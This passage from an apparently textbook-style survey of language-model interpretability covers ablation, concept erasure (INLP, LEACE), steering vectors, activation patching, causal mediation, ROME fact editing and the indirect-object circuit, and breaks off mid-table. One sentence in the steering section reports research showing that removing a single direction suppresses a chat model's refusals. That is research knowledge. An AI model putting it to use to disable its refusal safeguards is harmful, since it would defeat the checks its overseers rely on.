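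This combination of ablation, stored values and connection weights closely resembles what mechanistic interpretability researchers would soon call a circuit. It is also good evidence that the model did not rely only on shortcuts, at least for these constructions. Lakretz and colleagues replicated the key findings in models trained with other random seeds and settings.

Ablating single units revealed only part of the mechanism. On easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy", removing either number unit made little difference. A linear probe could also read the subject's number from the other units, but only until the next noun overwrote it. Lakretz and colleagues found ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did.

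The results also depended on the test sentences. On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Testing only on these sentences would have missed the singular unit's part in the long-range mechanism.

### What a single neuron means

Researchers use ablation to find the neurons that matter to a given behaviour. They also start from a neuron, collect the sentences that activate it most strongly, and look for what those sentences have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the answer can depend on which dataset the sentences come from. The top sentences for a neuron or a direction may share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different, equally obvious theme in another.

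Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's hidden states and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of possible English. In a dataset of questions about products, the sentences that activate a neuron most will be questions about products, whatever the neuron responds to in general. They therefore recommend repeating such analyses on several datasets. An ablation study can go wrong in the same way, because a unit's effect on one set of sentences may not hold for another.

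A probe can replace the human reader in finding relevant neurons. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed a supervised method for finding the neurons most relevant to a linguistic property, and an unsupervised method for finding neurons whose activity correlates across several networks. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi surveyed such work in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2022). In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), Antverg and Belinkov objected to the usual practice of ranking neurons with a probe and then judging the ranking by the same probe's accuracy, because a good probe can make a poor ranking look good. They also argued that such rankings identify neurons that encode a property, which may not be the ones the model uses.

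Many neurons do not have a single meaning. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described how one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic. In the same year, Mu and Andreas tried to describe neurons in image and language models with logical combinations of concepts. They also found neurons that responded to unrelated things.

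A neuron can be polysemantic because the model's features don't line up with its neurons. For example, in a model with two neurons and two features, a plural subject might add (1, 1) to the neurons' values, and past tense might add (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, though the second responds to tense with the opposite sign. Their sum depends only on number, and their difference depends only on tense, so the right unit of analysis here is a direction. If there are more features than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, and reading one feature will pick up some interference from others. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features, are one response to this problem.

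*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that, across a range of models, a single direction mostly captures whether a text is positive or negative. Intervening on that direction changed the models' behaviour, both in toy tasks and on real film reviews.

### Projecting a property out of the hidden state

To remove a property that is spread over many neurons, a researcher can delete the direction that a probe uses to read it. If $w$ contains the weights of a linear probe, the projection is

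$$P = I - \frac{w w^{\mathsf T}}{w^{\mathsf T} w}, \qquad Ph = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

The fraction measures how far $h$ extends along $w$, and the formula subtracts that amount. Since $w \cdot (Ph) = 0$ for every hidden state, the probe now gives the same answer for all of them. The set of vectors whose dot product with $w$ is zero is the nullspace of the probe.

One projection is usually not enough to remove a property, because a new probe can often find it along another direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a second probe on the projected hidden states, project again, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

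A small example has four hidden states with two numbers each. The linear classifier that separates the plurals from the singulars by the widest margin uses only the first number, so $w = (1, 0)$. The first projection sets that number to zero.

| Subject | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Plural | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Singular | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
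| Singular | (−3, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |

After the first round, a probe that predicts "plural" when the second number is greater than 1 still gets three of the four right. A second round removes this information and everything else, since the example has only two dimensions. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but each round still removes one, or several if the property has more than two values.

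Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP mainly to reduce bias. In one experiment, they used it to try to remove the difference between words with male and female associations from static word embeddings. Over 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still do so with 85.0% accuracy. INLP guarantees only that linear probes will fail. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the information that remains.

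### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can predict a property better than a constant answer if and only if the hidden states have the same average for every value of the property. Grammatical number shows why equal averages are sufficient. A linear probe's average score for the plurals is its score for the average plural. Because the loss functions normally used in training are convex, the probe's average loss on the plurals can't be lower than its loss at that average, and the same goes for the singulars. If the two averages are equal, the probe can therefore do no better than a constant answer.

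Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. It needs no repeated training:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

$W$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, and $W^+$ undoes the rescaling. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ contains the covariances between the hidden state and the labels, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ picks out the part of the rescaled hidden state that is correlated with them. For a property with two values and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

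$$r(x) = x - \frac{a \cdot (x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{a \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad a = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages. LEACE moves each hidden state along $\delta$, but it uses a different direction, $a$, to decide how far.

In the example, the average plural is (2, 1) and the average singular is (−2, −1), so $\delta = (4, 2)$. The covariance matrix is

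$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ -3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the first plural, $a \cdot x = 6 - 4 = 2$ and $a \cdot \delta = 8 - 4 = 4$. LEACE therefore subtracts half of $\delta$, and (3, 2) becomes (1, 1). The table compares this with INLP and with mean projection, which removes the direction $\delta$ using the ordinary projection formula.

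| Subject | Original | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| Plural | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (−1, −1) |
| Singular | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| Singular | (−3, −2) | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 7 | 6.8 | 5 |

After LEACE, the plurals and singulars are identical as groups, but the difference between the two plurals is still (2, 2). Mean projection also makes the groups identical, but it shrinks the remaining differences considerably. Belrose and colleagues point out that earlier methods were based on the assumption that an orthogonal projection must be the least damaging edit. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a given subspace, but LEACE can choose a better subspace.

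In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single mean projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. Most of INLP's other effects came after linear probes could no longer detect gender.

### Pushing the model towards the right verb

Researchers can also use a probe's direction to add information. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied the same LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues later analyzed. They first trained linear probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's internal values at each word. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb, the probes often failed as early as the subject, before any attractor appeared.

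So they intervened there. They let the LSTM read up to the subject, paused it, and applied probes to its hidden state and memory cell in both layers. They then changed these values slightly to bring each probe's prediction closer to the correct answer, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. For a logistic probe with weights $w$, the change is

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(z - p)\,w,$$

where $z$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, $p$ is the probability of plural according to the probe, and $\eta$ was 0.5. If the subject is plural and the probe gives this a probability of only 0.2, the hidden state moves by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times $w$. If the probe is already confident and right, the state barely moves.

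The intervention raised the LSTM's accuracy on the agreement test of Gulordava and colleagues from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense ones. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the original LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the intervention, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability, and its predictions for the words between "estimate" and the verb hardly changed.

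The test has 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, so these percentages correspond to a net gain of only three ordinary sentences and 18 nonsense ones. The method also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can't be used to improve a model's grammar in practice. But the result is valuable evidence about the probe. The change made at the subject persisted through the following words and affected the choice of verb, which would be unlikely if the probe had picked up an accidental pattern that the LSTM ignored.

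### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested how removing a linguistic property changes a model's predictions. They used INLP to remove each of six properties from the last hidden states of BERT-base, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how often the top prediction was still correct.

Any large edit might damage a model, whatever information it removes, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. If this did as much harm as INLP, there was no evidence that BERT used the property. In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy without any edit was about 94%.

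| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
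| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information did not harm BERT's ability to predict words. The type of grammatical relation was harder for a probe to identify, yet removing that information destroyed almost all of BERT's ability to predict words.

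Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't indicate how important a property is to the model. They reported no significant correlation between the two ($p = 0.871$), but with only six properties, even a fairly strong correlation would not have reached significance. The result for grammatical relations is also weak because removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT-base's hidden states leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions hurt performance nearly as much. The results for phrase boundaries and the 12-tag version of part of speech are better evidence, because removing random directions there had almost no effect on BERT's performance.

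In a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether INLP had removed more than its target. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, where INLP must have deleted other useful information too.

They also compared accuracy across types of words, this time hiding the word that BERT had to predict. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". The smaller drop for nouns makes sense, because knowing that the hidden word is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, while knowing that it is a determiner leaves only a few.

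### Why the two results differ

Giulianelli and colleagues found that a probe's direction affected the model's behavior, while Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could successfully detect information that the model's predictions did not depend on. The two experiments test different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Adding information along a direction tests whether later computation responds to that direction, while removing it tests whether the model's performance depends on it. If the model also stores the information elsewhere, as the LSTM does for grammatical number in easy sentences, adding it may have a strong effect even though removing it has none.

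The choice of property and task also matters. The number of the subject determines whether the verb is "suggest" or "suggests", and the test consisted entirely of such choices. It is much less clear why BERT should need information about where a phrase begins to predict a word that is already in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The effect is small, but it goes the expected way.

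The experiments also differed in where they intervened. Giulianelli and colleagues changed the LSTM's state at the subject, when it still had several words to process. In the main amnesic experiment, only the word-prediction layer came after the edit. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. They tested this by removing properties from each layer in turn. When the word to be predicted was masked, removing information about where phrases start had the most effect in layers 5 and 7, though the effect was not large. Removing part of speech had the most effect around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could predict it accurately only towards the last layers.

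That last finding is a problem for the way Tenney and colleagues located linguistic processing in BERT. When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy most in layer 11, by 41 points, although probes could read that information at every layer. The layer where a property is easiest to read, or first becomes readable, can therefore be a poor guide to where the model depends on it.

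Later layers can restore a property that has been removed from an early layer. When the word was visible and INLP removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers could rebuild the property from the nonlinear traces that INLP leaves behind or from neighbouring words. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the property from every layer in sequence. Belrose and colleagues used it to measure how much large language models rely on part of speech.

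### Whether erasure removes only its target

Interpreting a removal experiment requires knowing what was removed. For a property with two values, LEACE deletes at most one direction, which is a great improvement on INLP, which deletes dozens or hundreds. But LEACE also removes other information that is correlated with the labels. If sentences with plural subjects are longer in the dataset, the difference between the average singular and plural representations will partly reflect length, and LEACE will remove some information about length along with number.

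SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, lets the researcher protect a second property $Y$. In the notation used above, it requires

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

The first condition erases $Z$ and the second preserves the covariance between the hidden state and $Y$. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of a single framework based on such covariances. The conditions can't both hold if $Z$ and $Y$ lie along exactly the same direction. The researcher also has to know in advance what to protect, which is often clear in fairness applications but usually isn't in an experiment meant to discover what a model uses.

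Erasure can also leave too much behind. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender might be undetectable across a whole dataset of professional biographies and still be detectable among the nurses alone. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, and the four groups are the same size. The average for women and the average for men are then both zero, so LEACE does not change this number. Yet anyone who knows the profession can read the gender from it perfectly. A language model that already represents the profession could in principle combine it with this number in a later layer to recover the gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) centers on this distinction between erasure over the whole dataset and erasure within each class of the task.

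The same paper notes that equal averages don't make every linear score useless for ranking. For example, suppose four plurals score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four singulars score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but answering "plural" whenever the score is positive is still right for six of the eight. The guarantee covers a probe's average loss, which the two extreme values make very large, not its accuracy.

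Other methods go beyond linear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a small neural network to choose an edit for each hidden state, so different hidden states can move in different directions. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, has since derived the smallest possible edit when the new hidden state can be any function of the old one. No method can rule out every possible decoder without destroying useful information, so a removal experiment that shows no effect is hard to interpret. The model may not use the property, or it may use a form of it that the erasure left in place.

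### Steering vectors

The practice of adding a direction to a hidden state now goes by the name of steering. It differs from the method of Giulianelli and colleagues mainly in using the same shift for every input, so nobody has to supply the correct answer each time:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters used the term for vectors they found by optimisation and added to GPT-2's hidden states to make it produce a chosen sentence. In 2023, Turner and colleagues obtained one with much less computation, by subtracting GPT-2 XL's hidden states on one prompt from those on another, such as "Hate" from "Love". Many researchers now use more texts, subtracting the average hidden state over one set from the average over a contrasting set, which gives the same kind of difference that mean projection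 removes.

Steering became popular in AI safety research because it changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request, since removing it suppressed refusals and adding it caused them.

The experiments have the same logic as those on the sentiment neuron and on agreement, though the behaviours are more complex. In all of them, a strong shift can put the hidden state far outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the model's response there may not reflect how it normally computes its answer.

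## Swapping activations between inputs

Adding a steering vector or erasing a direction can create a hidden state unlike any that ordinary text produces. Activation patching reduces this problem by using only values that the model has computed. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

### A single swap

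Take the minimal pair "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The fragments have the same number of tokens, so every hidden state in one run has a counterpart in the other. The experiment needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The keys to the cabinet", and the researcher saves its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The key to the cabinet".
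3. In the patched run, the model reads "The key to the cabinet" again, but the researcher overwrites one value, such as the hidden state of the second word at layer 5, with the value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual.

Let $d = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}$ be the model's preference for the plural verb. The normalised recovery is the fraction of the gap between the first two runs that the swap closes:

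$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If copying one head's output raises $d$ to 1, the recovery is $(1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6$. Here are invented results for several swaps in a 48-layer model.

| Value copied from the clean run | $d$ after the swap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
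| Hidden state at "keys", layer 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden state at "cabinet", layer 5 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| Output of one head at "cabinet", layer 20 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hidden state at "keys", layer 30 | −2 | 0 |
| Hidden state at "cabinet", layer 30 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

At layer 5, the relevant information is still at "keys". By layer 30 it has reached "cabinet", and one head at layer 20 seems to carry much of it. Recovery can be negative, or greater than 1 if the swap overshoots.

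The choice of pair determines which components the experiment can identify. These fragments differ only in number, so a head that detects that a verb should come next would have nearly the same output in both runs. Swapping that output would have almost no effect, even if the model's prediction depends heavily on the head.

The direction of the swap also matters. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the subject's number, copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the preference for "are", but copying its corrupted output into the clean run leaves that preference intact. If the model needs both heads, the first swap fails to restore the preference and the second removes it.

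Patching doesn't entirely avoid unusual states either. After the first swap in the table, the second word's hidden state comes from "keys" while all the others come from a sentence about one key. The model would never compute this combination by itself.

### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the statistics for such experiments from causal research in medicine and other fields. Suppose a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. In a language model, the change of input corresponds to the drug, and the mediator is a neuron or attention head.

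They studied gender bias in GPT-2. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured the ratio

$$y = \frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})},$$

and then changed "nurse" to "man". The three effects are:

- **Total effect:** the relative change in $y$ when the text changes from "nurse" to "man".
- **Direct effect:** the relative change when the text changes but the mediator keeps the value it had for "nurse".
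- **Indirect effect:** the relative change when the text still contains "nurse" but the mediator takes the value it has for "man".

A patching experiment measures the indirect effect. In their example, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", so the ratio of the two was $y \approx 0.14$. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so $y \approx 13.1$. The total effect is therefore $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. If copying a single neuron's value from the "man" run raised $y$ for the nurse from 0.14 to 0.21, that neuron's indirect effect would be $0.21/0.14 - 1 = 0.5$.

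Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions produced 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for GPT-2 XL, but only 0.12 for a GPT-2 small with random weights, so nearly all of the effect comes from training. Changing 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

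To study attention heads, they used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the full set includes heads with opposing effects.

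Vig and colleagues also compared changing components one at a time with changing them together. The separate effects of attention heads added up to nearly their joint effect, but those of the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, compared with a joint effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons work synergistically, but part of this gap comes from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each raise $y$ by 4%, their separate effects add up to 4, but together they multiply $y$ by $1.04^{100} \approx 50$, even though no neuron affects how another works. The logit difference avoids this problem because independent contributions to it add up.

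### Agreement with and without intervening words

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson and colleagues (2021) applied the same analysis to subject-verb agreement. They switched the subject between singular and plural and measured the effect on the ratio of the wrong verb form to the right one. They used 300 prompts for each of six constructions, including simple agreement ("The athlete confuses"), one or two adverbs before the verb ("The kids gently admire") and an attractor, which is another noun between the subject and the verb ("The mother behind the cars approves").

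When the verb directly followed the subject, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000. The preference for the right form was always stronger for plural subjects than for singular ones. If it were equally strong for both, an effect of 1,000 would mean that the right form was about 32 times as probable as the wrong one, since $32 \times 32 \approx 1{,}000$. Attractors reduced the effect, as expected from earlier behavioural tests, but adverbs increased it. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that this is because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Larger models chose the right form more often, but not necessarily by a wider margin.

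Finlayson and colleagues then swapped the activations of individual neurons and plotted the indirect effect of the strongest 5% in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effect kept rising towards the last layer. When one or more adverbs came between them, the effect peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. Transformer-XL, a related model, showed the same two patterns, but XLNet, which was trained on many different word orders, showed only one.

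Part of this contrast may follow from the architecture. Vig and colleagues swapped neurons at the profession word, which corresponds to the subject here. In "The athlete", the subject is the last token, so its top hidden state directly determines the logits for the verb. In "The kids gently", the logits come from the top hidden state at "gently". No later attention head can move information from "kids" to "gently" after the top layer, so changing "kids" there must have no effect on the verb. The two patterns are therefore weaker evidence for two mechanisms than they appear. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers would also need to know which heads move the information and whether the same neurons respond to it after it arrives.

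Constructions shared some of their most important neurons, and similar constructions tended to share more of them. In GPT-2 Medium, this overlap matched human intuitions about syntactic similarity most closely at layer 21 of 24. Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent, interpretable results for attention heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that causal studies of what constructions share have mainly focused on the token level, and that the role of individual heads remains largely unexplored.

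### Testing a proposed algorithm

Mediation analysis measures how much a component matters, but not what it computes. In 2020, another group used swaps to test a specific hypothesis about this. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied a BERT trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but with "not" in both sentences the implication runs the other way. A simple algorithm gets every such example right:

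1. Work out the relation between the two words that differ, such as "flowers" and "plants", and store it in a variable.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Return the result.

After fine-tuning, BERT was 90% accurate on negated examples with word pairs it had not seen negated before. Its outputs therefore matched the algorithm quite well, but its internal computation might still have been different. Probes could detect the relation between the words at 34 of the 36 locations tested, which did little to narrow down where BERT used it.

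To test this, the researchers made the same change in the algorithm and in BERT. Let $i$ and $j$ be two examples. In the algorithm, they replaced the stored relation for $i$ with the one for $j$. In BERT, they replaced the hidden state at some location $L$ in the same way, which they called an interchange intervention. If BERT implements the algorithm and stores the relation at $L$, the two outputs should agree:

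$$\text{Algorithm}_{\,\text{relation}(i) \to \text{relation}(j)}(i) = \text{BERT}_{\,L(i) \to L(j)}(i).$$

The most promising location was the third-layer hidden state of the changed word in the second sentence. They ran a swap there for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million in all. They found four subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which every swap gave the output that the algorithm predicts. If swaps changed the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$, so BERT clearly had some of the algorithm's structure. But the largest subset is less than 4% of the data, and its examples involve only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so the result supports little more than the partial match they claim. Their search was not exhaustive, so larger subsets might exist.

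*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) formalized this method. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$ at location $L_1$ and then adds $z$. If the hypothesis is right, copying the value at $L_1$ from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should change the output from 6 to $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. If $L_1$ held only $x$, the output would be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$, and if the network didn't use $L_1$, it would still be 6. A swap can therefore show what a location contributes as well as whether it affects the output.

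If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The network can have many more connections than the algorithm, as long as groups of its neurons respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do. Real networks usually meet this standard only in part. The researchers therefore looked for the largest set of examples on which the predictions held, and required at least some of the swaps to change the correct output, because otherwise a location with no effect on anything could pass the test.

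Geiger and colleagues compared BERT and an LSTM on a harder logical task, where the models' accuracies were 88.5% and 46.3%. For almost every step of the proposed algorithm, the swaps behaved as predicted on a substantial set of examples for BERT and on much smaller sets for the LSTM. Probes again found the relevant information almost everywhere, but only a few locations passed the intervention test. The swaps therefore gave much stronger evidence of how BERT used the information than a probe could. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, also from 2021, made the same test part of training to produce networks that implement a chosen algorithm.

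### Tracing and editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching they called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the correct next word is "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" instead of using a second sentence, and this usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time from the noise-free run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

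Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

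They tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of one feed-forward module. Its second matrix $W$ converts neuron values into an update to the hidden state, so one can think of it as looking up a value for a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key $k_*$ from the module's neurons at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix so that this key gives that output:

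$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys usually vary, and including it limits damage to other associations. The new weights map $k_*$ to $v_*$ because $\hat{W}k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning at 99.6%.

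A successful edit confirms that tracing found the right place only if edits elsewhere work less well. Hase and colleagues made that comparison in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that tracing results gave no insight into which layer would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. For one variant of the editing problem, tracing results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

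This result removes the main independent support for the claim that facts are stored where tracing finds the largest effects. It does not show that tracing is wrong, because tracing and editing test different things. An edit adds a new vector to the residual stream, and later layers take the sum as input, so a strong enough vector can override the old answer even if the model retrieved it somewhere else.

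*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) criticised both parts of the argument. Many facts did not have the reported tracing pattern, and ROME performed much worse when the test used a synonym or reversed the relation between subject and answer. The paper concluded that ROME edits an association between particular tokens rather than knowledge. It also used ROME to change "are" to "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". Because ROME can change verb forms as well as facts, a successful edit is poor evidence that a module specialises in facts.

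### The indirect-object circuit

Causal tracing identifies places in a model but doesn't make clear the steps between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Over 100,000 such sentences, it gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

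For the second run, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition that identifies the answer. They also developed path patching, a more selective form of patching. Swapping a head's output normally affects every later head that uses it, so the result mixes direct and indirect effects. Path patching changes the output only along direct paths to a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's queries, without affecting other heads.

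Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards:

1. A few late heads had large direct effects on the logits. The three strongest positive ones attended mainly to "Mary" and copied the name to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. As a check, they applied these heads' value and output matrices to names in general. The input name was among the top five predicted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
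2. The name movers need something to direct them to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching to their queries identified four heads that attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to both occurrences of that name.
3. Those heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition of "John". Some do this directly. Others are induction heads, which here signal that a name has occurred before rather than predicting what follows it.

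The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group reduces the logit of the correct name, perhaps to limit the model's losses when it is wrong. Another copies the name only when the researchers disable the usual name movers. These backup heads are a serious problem for ablation because others can take over when an important head is removed, making that head seem unimportant.

Wang and colleagues set three standards for their circuit. It should perform the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), contain every component the model uses for the task (completeness) and contain no unnecessary ones (minimality). To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full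 model and compared the results. The circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests.

The explanation covers only attention heads. The researchers left the feed-forward modules in place, and the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer. The choice of measure also matters, because a circuit that explains why "Mary" scores higher than "John" need not explain every case where the model fails to produce the right name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task as a test bed, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the paper's own prompts.

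### Aims, units and standards of success

These studies all use the same basic operation, but they differ in what they swap and what they try to establish.

| Study | What they swapped | The second input | Main test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Neurons and attention weights | A gendered word or pronoun in place of the original | Share of the total effect |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Neurons | A subject of the opposite number | Size of the effect by layer and construction |
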